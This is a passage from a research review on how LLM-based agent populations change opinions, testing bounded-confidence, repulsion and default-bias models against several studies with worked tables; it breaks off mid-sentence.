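If the response fades gradually instead of stopping, the threshold depends on how weak a response the researcher counts as zero. Suppose the probability of moving towards a post is 50% at a distance of 0.2, 60% at 0.4 and 0.6, and then 54%, 46%, 38%, 30%, 22%, 15% and 8% in steps of 0.2 from 0.8 to 2.0. These numbers are invented, but the curve peaks where the measured ones do and ends at GPT-4.1 mini's value. Four reasonable cut-offs would each place the threshold at a different distance on this curve.

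| ε is the largest distance at which... | ε on the −1 to 1 scale | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| the response is still at its peak | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| more than half of the agents respond | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| the response is at least half its peak | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| at least 10% of the agents respond | 1.8 | 0.9 |

A least-squares fit avoids choosing a cut-off by hand. The step function closest to this curve has a height of 48% and drops to zero after 1.4, but it typically misses the actual values by about 12 percentage points. Reporting only the fitted ε would hide this poor fit.

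In a dense population, the Hegselmann-Krause model usually predicts consensus at all four cut-off values. In a large sparse network, where consensus requires a cut-off of about 0.5 of the scale, the model predicts separate groups at the first two values and consensus at the last two. A researcher who chose the cut-off after seeing how the agents' discussion ended could therefore make the model fit either outcome.

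The measured curves also count opinion changes in both directions, and agents sometimes moved away from a post. Bounded confidence concerns only movement towards an opinion, so ε should be estimated only from responses that moved towards the post.

Every cut-off treats weak responses to opinions beyond it as zero, although these responses can affect what happens to a population. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues placed 20 GPT-4.1 mini agents at −1 and 20 at +1, with a few links between the two groups. In a bounded-confidence model with any ε below 2, no agent would move. In the simulation, polarisation fell before levelling off within 100 steps. If an agent has an 8% chance of responding to each opposing post, it has a 57% chance of moving at least once after ten of them. It is then closer to the other side, whose posts have more effect on it. However, agents at the ends of the scale can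 only move inwards, so random changes of label would also have reduced polarisation. Running the same groups without any links between them would show how much these random changes reduce it.

### Distant opinions and extreme agents

Only agents with extreme opinions can encounter the most distant opinions. On a scale from −1 to 1, an agent at 0 is at most 1.0 away from any other agent, and only agents at opposite ends are 2.0 apart. If extreme agents resist every post, near or far, the average response will fall with distance even though distance has no effect.

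A simple calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose an agent's probability of changing its opinion depends only on that opinion, x, and equals 0.9 − 0.8·|x|, so neutral agents change 90% of the time and those at either end 10%. The table gives the average probability for all combinations of opinions on the eleven-step scale.

| Distance | Recipients at an end of the scale | Average probability of changing |
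|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 13% | 54% |
| 1.0 | 17% | 50% |
| 1.4 | 25% | 34% |
| 1.8 | 50% | 18% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 10% |

These agents ignore distance, yet their curve rises slightly, peaks at 0.6 and then falls steeply, much like the curves that Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues describe. The ends of the scale also add to the effect, because an agent that already has the most extreme label cannot become more extreme in response to an opposing post, so the program records no change.

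To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to tabulate the responses by the recipient's own opinion as well as by distance. The following four cases would be enough if ε is 0.8 in the first explanation.

| Recipient | Post | Distance | If only distance matters | If only extremity matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | Responds | Resists |
| −1.0 | +0.6 | 1.6 | Ignores | Resists |
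| 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 | Responds | Responds |
| 0 | +1.0 | 1.0 | Ignores | Responds |

The 6,050 responses per model already include all of these combinations, so this comparison requires no new experiment.

It would still leave a difference in tone. The researchers asked authors to hedge mild opinions and state strong ones decisively, so distant posts tend to be blunter. In a separate test, they showed agents at −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6 the same favourable post, with or without a sentence saying that anyone who disagrees "just isn't paying attention". Without that sentence, 53% of the agents moved towards the author, and the average movement across all responses was 0.23. Adding it reduced these figures to 27% and 0.06, although the distances were the same in both conditions, from 0.4 to 0.6 of the scale. An ε measured with polite posts would therefore be too large for a hostile discussion.

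The instructions may also have shaped the curve. The prompt said that one post usually changes little, that a convincing post may persuade, "especially one expressing a view close to yours", and that a strongly opposing one can provoke resistance. It mentioned no particular distance, so the position of the peak and the differences between models are still informative. But an agent that simply followed this description would respond less to distant opinions whatever its own tendencies. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment without these sentences to measure those tendencies.

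### Acceptance that depends on direction

In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) did not tell their agents how people respond to views close to or far from their own. The 140 agents debated the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Opinions ran from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In each encounter, one agent argued for its view, and the other could accept the argument and move one point closer, reject it and move one point away, or ignore it and keep its opinion.

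The researchers tabulated acceptance rates for each pairing of the two agents' opinions, so the effect of distance can be separated from that of the agent's own position. Agents based on Mistral-7B accepted an opinion more often the more it agreed with the statement under discussion, whatever their own opinion. They were reluctant to accept even mild disagreement with the statement, including when they disagreed with it too and the other opinion was therefore close to their own. Agents based on Llama-3-8B accepted almost any opinion, and some that agreed with the statement accepted strong disagreement with it every time.

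In a revised version with ten runs per condition, Cau and colleagues plotted acceptance against signed distance, the other agent's opinion minus the agent's own. Mistral agents accepted more than 60% of opinions more favourable to the statement than their own, but as few as 20% of less favourable ones. Under a confidence threshold, acceptance would fall with distance in both directions. Plotting the same data against absolute distance would hide this pattern, because the two rates would average about 40% at each distance, and the resulting flat line would suggest that the agents accept opinions regardless of content.

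Llama agents responded more evenly in the two directions. The revised version describes them inconsistently. Its results section rules out bounded confidence, but its conclusion attributes "a form of bounded confidence" to Llama because nearby opinions influenced these agents more, which does not by itself establish a threshold. The abstract of the published article, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), includes only the denial of bounded confidence.

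The runs that started with about half of the agents at each end of the scale are harder to reconcile with a threshold. With any ε shorter than the whole scale, no agent would have moved. In the first version of the study, populations based on either model moved quickly towards agreement with the statement, whether it said that the ship was the same or that it was different. Since the two statements contradict each other, the agents were drawn towards agreeing with whichever one they read, not towards one solution of the puzzle.

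This pull was less consistent in the ten-run version, where Llama agents that discussed the "different" statement starting from evenly spread opinions mostly ended in mild disagreement. The prompt may also have distorted the count of ignored opinions. It described the third option as ignoring "your original opinion", but the program treated that answer as keeping the original opinion. Agents may therefore have chosen to reject distant arguments that they would otherwise have ignored.

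### The same network with two different models

In a later study, *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, agents based on one model behaved at first as if they had a threshold. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) used the same debate with 100 agents, each starting at one end of the scale or the other. They varied homophily, agents' tendency to be linked to others with the same opinion, and ran each population for 100 rounds.

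Agents based on Llama 3.2 3B drifted towards agreement, and did so within about 20 rounds when most links connected opponents. Agents based on Gemma 3 4B hardly moved. At the end, half still strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed, even in networks where they met only opponents. Someone who saw only the Gemma agents could conclude that they had a confidence threshold smaller than the full range of the opinion scale.

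The researchers then told each agent how opinions were distributed among its neighbours. The Gemma populations now shifted towards agreement when agents had many links to opponents. A Gemma agent with a low opinion moved closer to one with a high opinion in nearly every encounter when most of its neighbours supported the move. A fixed threshold on the distance between two opinions cannot explain this, because the opinions started just as far apart as before. The original agents may have had a strong general reluctance to change, which the opinions of several neighbours could overcome.

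The Llama agents drifted towards agreement even in a condition where 90 agents strongly disagreed, ten strongly agreed, and everyone knew their neighbours' opinions. "Agree" became the most common opinion at every level of homophily except complete separation. Averaging would have kept the population close to the majority, and under bounded confidence opinions would not have changed. A model bias towards agreement explains the result more easily, since agents that follow the majority would have moved towards disagreement.

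Cau and colleagues also found that Llama agents changed their opinion more often after meeting someone from the opposite half of the scale than someone from their own half. Bounded confidence predicts the reverse, but the program did not allow any change when two agents held identical opinions. Such pairs occur only within the same half, so they lower its average rate of change. The study does not report a comparison of agents one, two and three points apart, which would avoid this problem.

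### How many peers disagree

The Gemma result suggests that several distant opinions may have an effect that a single one lacks. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) varied the number of peers who disagreed with an agent. They reminded the agent of its earlier answer to a yes-or-no question, told it what percentage of its ten peers had given the opposite answer, and asked for a final answer. The questions concerned green energy, mandatory vaccination and responsible AI, and they repeated each case 30 times.

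The probability that an agent switched its answer followed an S-shaped curve as the share of peers who disagreed rose. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents usually switched only when a clear majority of peers disagreed, but the share required varied with the type of question and the direction of the switch. On questions about values, half of the agents switched from yes to no when 85% of peers disagreed, and from no to yes when 63% did. On questions about attitudes, the figures were 63% and 93%. The researchers repeated only one set of questions with GPT-4o mini, which switched when just 40 to 50% of peers disagreed.

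Researchers call both this tipping point and ε a threshold, but the tipping point is a share of peers, while ε is a distance between opinions. If yes and no stand for the two ends of a scale, every dissenting peer is as far away as possible, and an agent with an ε smaller than that distance would never switch, even if all ten peers disagreed. The agents did switch, but yes-or-no answers can't establish how far apart two opinions are, since a peer who answers no may be only slightly against.

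Simple averaging explains some of these results. Suppose an agent gives its own answer a weight w, divides the rest equally among its peers and then chooses the answer closer to the average. It switches when (1 − w) times the share of peers who disagree exceeds one half. A tipping point of 85% corresponds to a w of 0.41, and one of 63% to 0.21. A tipping point below 50% would require a negative weight, so GPT-4o mini's behaviour needs another explanation, such as a default preference for the other answer or a particular sensitivity to disagreement.

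Agents also gave other opinions a lot of weight in the free discussions of *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, which fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to groups of five. The agents' average susceptibility to the discussion was over 80% for every language model, but this figure doesn't distinguish between peers with similar opinions and peers with distant ones. The Friedkin-Johnsen model fitted agents based on Mistral Large worst, so a researcher could add a distance cut-off to the equations and check whether the fit improves for those agents in particular.

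Nobody appears to have measured how the leading models of late 2026 respond to opinions at different distances from their own. The models in these experiments are mostly small or several generations old, and their results are a poor guide to stronger ones. With identical prompts, GPT-4o mini responded to the most distant posts three times as often as GPT-4.1 mini, and on identical networks the opinions of Llama agents drifted while those of Gemma agents did not. Researchers who want a value of ε for an agent population would therefore have to measure it with the model and prompt they intend to use.

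## Agents that move away from the opinion they meet

The experiments on distance mostly counted how often agents changed their opinion, and some of those changes were movements away from the post, which bounded-confidence models cannot produce. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how far and in which direction agents move, using eight open language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The paper concludes that some opinions repel the agents and that bounded confidence therefore cannot describe them.

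### How the experiment measures influence

Each exchange concerns one of 45 claims. Fifteen are true (octopuses have three hearts), fifteen are popular myths (bats are blind) and fifteen have no settled answer (humans will land on Mars before 2040). An agent's opinion is its credence, the probability it gives to the claim being true. The prompt is a short chat in which the agent appears to have already given a percentage, such as 20%. A new message then reports another participant's estimate, such as 80%, and asks for an updated answer. Combining the 45 claims with seven old credences from 0.05 to 0.95, seven peer credences and four wordings of the peer's message gives 8,820 exchanges per model. Another 315 per model have no peer and only ask the agent to reconsider. The total over eight models is 73,080 exchanges.

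Dhayalkar doesn't let the model write its answer. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, or here usually a single digit. The program reads these probabilities and calculates the average answer:

credence = (1/99) · Σ k · p(k), with the sum over all answers k from 00 to 99,

where p(k) is the probability that the model would answer k. If it would answer 20 with a probability of 60% and 80 with a probability of 40%, its credence is 0.44, although it would never write 44. This method avoids the noise of random sampling, but it merges different responses. An agent that usually ignores a peer and sometimes adopts the peer's opinion looks the same as one that always compromises.

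The realised weight λ (lambda) expresses the movement as a share of the gap:

λ = (new credence − old credence) / (peer's credence − old credence).

The table shows what λ means for an agent at 0.20 that hears a peer at 0.80.

| New credence | λ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5 | Averaging |
| 0.20 | 0 | Ignoring |
| 0.14 | −0.1 | Repulsion |
| 0.92 | 1.2 | Overshooting the peer |

When the two credences are close, a small movement produces a very large λ. Dhayalkar therefore calculates λ only for disagreements of at least 0.30, which leaves 5,040 exchanges per model.

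### How often agents left the range

Under any averaging rule, with or without a confidence threshold, an agent's new credence lies between its old one and its peer's. All eight models often produced credences outside that range. Dhayalkar also made a separate count of those that went against the agent's drift, which is the direction its credence moved when it had no peer. The last two columns give the average change in a pair's mean credence after each agent has heard the other.

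| Model | Left the range | Left it against the drift | λ below zero | Change in pair's mean, true claims | Change in pair's mean, myths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68.3% | 38.0% | 21.9% | +0.229 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% | +0.100 | +0.096 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.3% | 8.5% | 8.1% | +0.003 | −0.070 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.1% | 12.7% | 21.5% | +0.069 | −0.025 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.2% | +0.102 | −0.015 |
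| Gemma 2 9B | 38.0% | 4.9% | 24.2% | +0.107 | −0.040 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% | +0.187 | −0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% | +0.050 | −0.084 |

An agent can leave the range either through repulsion or by overshooting its peer. In one exchange out of seven, the peer has the same credence as the agent, so the range is a single point and any change counts as leaving it. The share of negative λ values measures repulsion more directly, but Dhayalkar did not correct it for drift.

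### Drift that looks like repulsion

Suppose an agent goes from 0.20 to 0.14 after hearing a peer's opinion of 0.80. Its λ is −0.1, so it appears to have moved away from the peer. But if the same agent falls to 0.10 without a peer, the peer pulled it up by 0.04. This drift can also hide repulsion. An agent that rises from 0.20 to 0.24 after hearing 0.80 has a positive λ, but if it would have risen to 0.30 without the peer, the peer pushed it down by 0.06.

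This matters for Gemma 2, which has the largest share of negative λ values. A negative λ means that the agent left the range on the side away from the peer. The published percentages imply that Gemma 2 had about 1,220 negative values but left the range against its drift in only about 430 exchanges. At least about 65% of its apparent repulsions therefore did not go against its drift. For Llama, the share is more than half. Some of these movements may still be repulsion, since a peer can push an agent further in the direction it was already going. For most of the other models, the percentages don't allow a useful estimate.

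A slightly negative λ can also come from the formula for credence, which turns an answer of 80 into 80/99, or 0.808, while the prompt's 80% counts as 0.80. An agent that hears 20% and repeats its own 80 therefore appears to move 0.008 away from the peer, which gives a λ of about −0.01. Without a margin for such small movements, the analysis would count an agent that completely ignores the peer as repelled.

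The exchanges without a peer are an imperfect baseline too, because their prompt says "Please reconsider your estimate", which an agent could take as a hint that its estimate was wrong. A second possible baseline is the 1,260 exchanges per model in which the peer repeats the agent's own credence, but agreement could make an agent more confident. Still, movement away from a distant peer would be much better evidence of repulsion if it remained after subtracting either baseline.

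Language models do not usually move away from opinions they disagree with. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compared how advice changed a model's confidence with how it would change that of an ideal observer using Bayes' rule. When the model could not see its earlier answer, its confidence shifted toward opposing advice 2.58 times as much as the ideal observer's would, and toward supporting advice 1.10 times as much.

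### Whether the results rule out bounded confidence

Dhayalkar is right that clear departures from the range rule out the exact rules of Hegselmann-Krause and Deffuant. But they also rule out DeGroot's rule, which has no threshold, so they are not evidence about the threshold. An agent could ignore all distant peers and still drift out of the range.

The table shows how similar ignoring and repulsion can then look. Two agents start at 0.20, drift down by 0.06 in every exchange, and move a fifth of the way towards peers within 0.4. One ignores peers beyond that distance, and the other moves away from them by a tenth of the gap.

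| Distance of the peer | New credence if it ignores distant peers | λ | New credence if distant peers repel it | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.170 | −0.20 | 0.170 | −0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.140 | −0.13 | 0.095 | −0.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.140 | −0.10 | 0.080 | −0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.140 | −0.08 | 0.065 | −0.18 |

Both agents have a negative λ beyond 0.4, although one of them has a perfect confidence threshold. Comparing their final credences with 0.14, the credence they would reach without a peer, distinguishes them. The agent with the threshold ignores distant peers and ends at exactly 0.14, while the other ends below it.

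Dhayalkar could make this comparison with the existing data, which include at least 360 exchanges per model at every distance. But the paper and its appendix report λ only by model and message wording, not by distance, so they don't show whether influence fades, stops or reverses as peers become more distant.

As in the experiments on distance, such a breakdown should also account for the agent's own credence. An agent at 0.05 that hears 0.95 can't have a λ below −0.056, however strongly the peer repels it, because its credence can't fall below 0.

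Dhayalkar did not fit a bounded-confidence model to the data either, and used DeGroot's rule with a weight fixed at 0.5 as the classical comparison. In populations of real agents, the rule's error in predicting the next credence was 1.28 to 4.05 times that of a table of each model's measured responses. A rule with a single preset weight was likely to predict less accurately than a table of 49 measured values per claim, so this comparison can't show how well a threshold combined with drift would have done.

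The result may also depend on the size of the language models, the largest of which has 9 billion parameters. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, agents based on the much larger DeepSeek V3 stayed close to the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which does not allow repulsion. However, the fit could still have been good if repulsion occurred occasionally.

### What a repulsion term can represent

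If agents move away from distant opinions, modellers can add a second, larger threshold to Deffuant's model, beyond which this happens. Jager and Amblard did so in *Uniformity, Bipolarization and Pluriformity Captured as Generic Stylized Behavior* (2004), simulating 400 people on a scale from −1 to 1. They based the change on social judgment theory, a psychological theory of persuasion in which people remain uncommitted about opinions between the two thresholds. This uncommitted zone is narrower when an issue matters more to them.

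| Attraction below | Repulsion above | Typical end state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.3) | Two camps at the extremes |
| 0.6 (0.3) | 1.2 (0.6) | Extreme camps and one group in the middle |
| 1.2 (0.6) | 1.6 (0.8) | Consensus |
| 0.2 (0.1) | 1.6 (0.8) | Five groups |

The first row has almost the same attraction threshold as the second but a much narrower uncommitted zone. As a result, people in the middle reject so many of the opinions they meet that they move away and the centre empties.

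Modellers can keep repelled opinions on the scale by resetting any that cross its ends or by making movements smaller near the ends, according to Starnini and colleagues. The choice may affect whether agents cluster at the extremes.

A repulsion term still can't represent everything Dhayalkar measured. In Jager and Amblard's model, two people with the same thresholds move by equal amounts in opposite directions, whether they attract or repel each other. Their mean therefore stays the same unless one of them reaches the end of the scale. In Dhayalkar's exchanges, the pair's mean changed by 0.069 to 0.252 on average, regardless of direction. A model of these agents needs a pull towards some default credence, whether or not it includes repulsion.

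Probine and colleagues add a pull towards a default opinion to averaging models of discussions about climate change, vaccines and gun control. If the default lies outside the range of opinions an agent has met, the pull can move the agent outside that range without repulsion. A researcher could add a confidence threshold to the same equation and test separately whether describing the agents requires a threshold, a repulsion term or neither.

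### From single exchanges to populations

Dhayalkar next placed 12 agents based on the same model in a network and let them exchange estimates for eight rounds. The experiment used four kinds of network and four claims, including the myths that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that humans use only 10% of their brains. The gap between the highest and lowest credence widened in 5.9 to 25.6% of rounds, depending on the model, but never widened under DeGroot's rule with the same starting opinions and encounters.

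For populations of 10,000, Dhayalkar replaced the language models with the tables of measured responses and estimated the values between the measured points. Dhayalkar ran 1,620 simulations of 30 rounds for each model. Populations based on four of the eight models tended to end up believing the two myths. Those based on Qwen2.5 7B did so in 83% of runs and those based on Gemma 3 in 88%, although both models had a slightly negative average change across the full set of 15 myths.

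For the six models whose figures the paper gives, more than 90% of runs without stubborn agents ended in consensus, which Dhayalkar defines as a standard deviation below 0.12. Strong repulsion should have split many of these populations into camps. The tables include every measured movement away from a peer, so whatever caused these movements, they seldom prevented agreement.

The wording of messages had a larger effect than the network. With identical networks and starting opinions, the average final credence of Qwen2.5 3B populations was 0.30 when peers sounded certain and 0.61 when they sounded unsure. The network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final mean. The paper's title is based on this result, but each agent heard only one neighbour per round, which gave the network little chance to affect the outcome.

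Agents can respond differently when they learn about many neighbours at once. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told agents based on Mistral 7B how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post. When two of ten had shared it, the agents almost never did so themselves. When 20 of 100 had, the agents shared it with a probability of 20 to 94%, depending on the post. Baumann and Starnini could use the responses of single agents to predict how far posts would spread, but only if they measured these responses separately for each number of contacts. Averaging over the number of contacts gave wrong predictions, especially in networks where some agents had many more contacts than others.

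Predictions based on single agents also depend on the claim. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, measured how agents based on Llama 3.1 8B judged claims about climate change. Before running groups of 32 agents, Fukushima registered a prediction that groups could no longer settle on the wrong answer once each agent read fewer than about 6.4 messages per round. The prediction failed, and the correct answer won in only 28 to 45% of discussions even when 75% of the agents started with it.

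Fukushima traced the failure to the agents' tendency to accept or reject a claim before reading any messages. This tendency differed between the claims used for measurement and those used in the discussions, while the influence of each message was much the same. Once Fukushima measured the tendency for each claim, the same message weights reproduced the outcomes. With Qwen3 8B, predictions from single agents matched the type of outcome in 15 of 16 conditions. The tendency therefore needs to be measured on the topic that agents will discuss.

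### Stubborn agents

In some of Dhayalkar's simulations, up to 10% of the agents kept a credence of 0.95 whatever they heard. These stubborn agents moved the final mean by at most 0.15, but they reduced the share of runs that ended in consensus from 90.7% to 16.7% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 100% to 0% for Llama. Dhayalkar concludes that stubborn agents fragment a population rather than persuade it.

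Part of this decline may come from how consensus is measured. Suppose 10% of agents stay at 0.95 and everyone else agrees on exactly 0.50. If the standard deviation includes the stubborn agents, it is 0.135, above the limit for consensus. The run would count as a failure to agree even though 90% of agents hold the same opinion. To show fragmentation, a researcher would have to count the groups among the remaining agents.

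Stubborn minorities do win in other tasks. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated a naming game, in which pairs of agents score points when both choose the same word from two options. It took the agents' responses from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), which had measured them in four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. In the network with the most unequal numbers of contacts, the median share of stubborn agents needed to overturn an established word was 16% when they were placed at random, 3% when they had the most contacts and 35% when they had the fewest.

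Sparse networks also slowed agreement up to twelvefold, and in two of 42 combinations of model and word pair they changed which word usually won. The naming game rewards agents for agreeing and Dhayalkar's task does not, so the results don't contradict each other. But they show that neither networks nor stubborn agents always have a weak effect on LLM agent populations.

### Factual claims and political attitudes

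Opinion modellers often apply the same equations to beliefs about facts and to attitudes. In *Models of Social Influence*, Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017) use "opinion" as a generic term for beliefs, attitudes and behaviour, so a credence is a legitimate test case for an opinion model. They also warn that a model that describes influence accurately in one setting may fail in another.

Dhayalkar's setting differs from a political discussion in ways that probably affect repulsion. The prompt describes a group estimation task and instructs agents to answer with a calibrated probability, given only as a number. Peers give no reasons and belong to no party. In social judgment theory, people reject more positions when an issue is important to them, but these agents have no persona that would make a question such as whether bats are blind important to them. Agents with political personas might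 therefore move away from opponents more often. That would not make them more human, because experiments on people have found little repulsion from distant opinions. In the online experiment in *Polarization on Social Media*, for example, participants moved towards the opposing opinions they read.

Credence also measures something different from support. Two agents can both be 90% sure that a carbon tax would reduce emissions and still disagree about whether to introduce one. A credence of 0.5 means that an agent doesn't know, whereas the midpoint of an attitude scale can also mean that the agent sees good arguments on both sides.

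Drift is more likely to carry over to political questions than repulsion is, but its direction may depend on how the researcher phrases the question. When Fukushima rewrote four false climate claims to say the opposite, the Llama groups switched from the wrong answer to the right one, because they had favoured whatever the claim asserted. But Dhayalkar's groups, which used the same model, rejected the two myths, with an average final credence of 0.14. The two myths are famous, and the model's training data probably contained many corrections of them.

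Political attitudes have no correct answer that could explain such a difference. To test whether agents move away from their political opponents' opinions, a researcher would therefore have to word each proposal both affirmatively and negatively, and compare every response with the one the same agent gives without hearing from anyone.

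## Fitting influence, similarity and model bias to agent discussions

Researchers don't know what an agent in a free discussion would have written without the others, but they can estimate its peers' influence by fitting an equation to many discussions. The equation predicts the agent's next opinion from its current opinion, the opinions it has encountered and a default stance. Researchers choose the weights on these three inputs that give the smallest prediction errors. If agents ignore distant opinions, predictions should improve when the weight on a peer's opinion depends on how far it is from the agent's own.

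### Separating the pull of a topic from the pull of a partner

Researchers have fitted such an equation to the simplest case, dialogues between two agents, using six language models and twelve topics, from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. They ran 25 dialogues for each combination of starting opinions, which ranged from −2 to 2. After every round, they asked both agents how far each agreed with a fixed statement. Like Dhayalkar, they calculated each opinion from the model's probabilities of giving each answer.

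The equation treats an agent's change of opinion as the sum of four influences. Interaction pulls the agent towards its partner's opinion, and topic bias pulls it towards the language model's default stance. Agreement bias pulls it towards agreeing with whatever statement the question contains, and anchoring bias pulls it towards the stance of the agent that opened the dialogue. Each influence has its own strength and fades over the rounds at its own rate. The fit is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each strength.

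To separate topic bias from agreement bias, the researchers also asked about the opposite of each statement. Suppose an agent's agreement rises by 0.3 when the statement is that vaccinations are necessary for public health, and falls by 0.1 when the statement is that they are not. Topic bias alone would cause changes of equal size in opposite directions, and agreement bias alone would cause two equal rises. Topic bias is therefore half the difference between the changes, or 0.2, and agreement bias is half their sum, or 0.1.

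For all six models, topic bias alone explained more of the agents' opinion changes than any other single influence. Interaction usually came second. Agreement bias was about as strong as topic bias for Llama 3.1 8B, close to zero for GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, and negative for Qwen2.5 7B, whose agents tended to disagree with the statement.

For GPT-4o mini and Grok, the two most capable models, interaction (coefficients of 0.013 and 0.004) was stronger than topic bias (0.006 and 0.002). This was because their topic bias was weak, not because they were more open to their partners. The other four models had higher interaction coefficients, from 0.014 to 0.037.

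The researchers left a bounded-confidence threshold to future work. Their data would be least informative about large differences of opinion, because some agents never adopted the extreme starting opinions they were assigned. One Llama agent, instructed to oppose vaccination strongly, wrote that it did not promote such views and then scored 1.99 in favour. Without agents at both ends of the scale, researchers can't observe how agents that far apart respond to each other.

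### Eight equations for the same discussions

Probine and colleagues used the same approach on networks of 30 agents that discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. They ran the discussions with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. For each of the nine combinations of model and topic, they estimated the weights from 24 discussions and tested the predictions on eight others. Their most complete equation is

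new opinion = λ_self · own opinion + λ_neigh · average of neighbours' opinions + λ₀ · starting opinion + λ_b · b,

where the four weights add up to one and b is a default opinion that all agents share. DeGroot's rule has only the first two terms, and Friedkin and Johnsen's has the first three. Probine and colleagues compared eight versions, with and without stubbornness, the default opinion and extra weight for similar neighbours. Two of the versions leave out the neighbours altogether.

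Adding the default opinion reduced the error in the predicted mean opinion by up to 88%. Starting opinions had little effect, with a weight below 0.04 in every case. The table gives the other values for the complete equation, including γ, which sets how strongly agents favour similar neighbours.

| Model and topic | Weight of neighbours | Weight of own opinion | Weight of default | Default opinion b | γ |
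|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, climate | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Gemma, gun control | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Gemma, vaccines | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 4.4 |
| Llama, climate | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Llama, gun control | 0.004 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Llama, vaccines | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 75 |
| Qwen, climate | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 1.2 |
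| Qwen, gun control | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.7 |
| Qwen, vaccines | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 2.7 |

The default opinion had more weight than the neighbours' opinions in all nine cases. The large weight of an agent's own opinion is less meaningful, because the program keeps an agent's previous score whenever the agent doesn't post during a time step. An agent that posts in 35% of steps would keep 65% of its old opinion on average, even if that opinion had no effect on its posts. Probine and colleagues therefore treat the size of this weight as a result of the time scale they chose.

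Knowing who was talking to whom barely improved predictions of the mean opinion. Removing the neighbour term from the equation, while keeping the default and starting opinions, changed the prediction error by less than 5% in every case.

The default opinion did not improve predictions of how far apart the agents' opinions were, which matters more for polarisation than their average. When Probine and colleagues added it to the Friedkin-Johnsen equation, the error in the predicted variance was 5 to 21% higher than under DeGroot's rule. An equation can therefore predict a population's average opinion accurately but still predict poorly whether the population will split.

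A control run can separate interaction from model bias without assuming any equation. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, each group run and its matching solo run began with the same first-round texts, so any later difference came from reading other agents. The solo runs lost roughly half to two-thirds as much variance as the groups, so that share of the loss would have happened without discussion. Interaction accounts for the rest, which is more than might be expected from the small neighbour weights in the table.

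### How similarity weighting differs from a threshold

In Probine and colleagues' similarity weighting, a neighbour at distance d has a weight proportional to exp(−γ · d). At γ = 0 all neighbours count equally, and as γ grows, more distant neighbours count for less. Unlike a confidence threshold, this weighting reduces influence gradually and never to zero.

Suppose an agent at −1 has one neighbour at −0.5 and another at +1. The table shows how the equation divides the neighbours' total influence between them.

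| γ | Share of the neighbour at −0.5 | Share of the neighbour at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 61% | 39% |
| 1.2 | 86% | 14% |
| 4.4 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The two shares always add up to 100%, which is a more important difference from bounded confidence than the gradual decline. If the agent's only neighbour is at +1, that neighbour gets the full weight λ_neigh, whatever γ is. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule with any ε below 2, it would get none. Even an infinite γ only makes agents listen to their most similar neighbour, however distant that neighbour is. Fitting the equation therefore tests whether agents prefer similar neighbours to dissimilar ones, and a poor result doesn't rule out a threshold.

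Probine and colleagues also fitted a version with a separate weight for every link in the network. Here an agent's own opinion is weighted against its neighbours', so a large γ could make the agent ignore everyone whose opinion is far from its own. They tried this version on Gemma discussing vaccines, where similarity weighting made the predictions for new discussions slightly worse, and on Llama discussing climate change, where the best γ they found was zero.

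In Probine and colleagues' detailed results, similarity weighting reduced prediction error by up to 15% when the equations had no default opinion. With a default opinion, it changed the error in the mean by about 2% or less in either direction. Their description of the effect as a few percent at most is therefore accurate only for the equations with a default opinion.

The missing default may explain this difference. Suppose an agent at 0.4 ignores its peers and moves 30% of the way to a default of 0.6, which takes it to 0.46. If it has just met a peer at 0.6, it seems to have moved 30% of the way towards that peer, but if the peer was at −0.8, it seems to have moved away by 5% of the gap. Once most agents have gathered around the default, most nearby peers are close to it, so agents will seem to follow similar peers and resist distant ones. A researcher who left the default out of the equation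 could mistake this for bounded confidence.

### Why distance leaves so little trace

Typical values from these fits show how hard it is to measure the effect of distance. Suppose an agent's next opinion is

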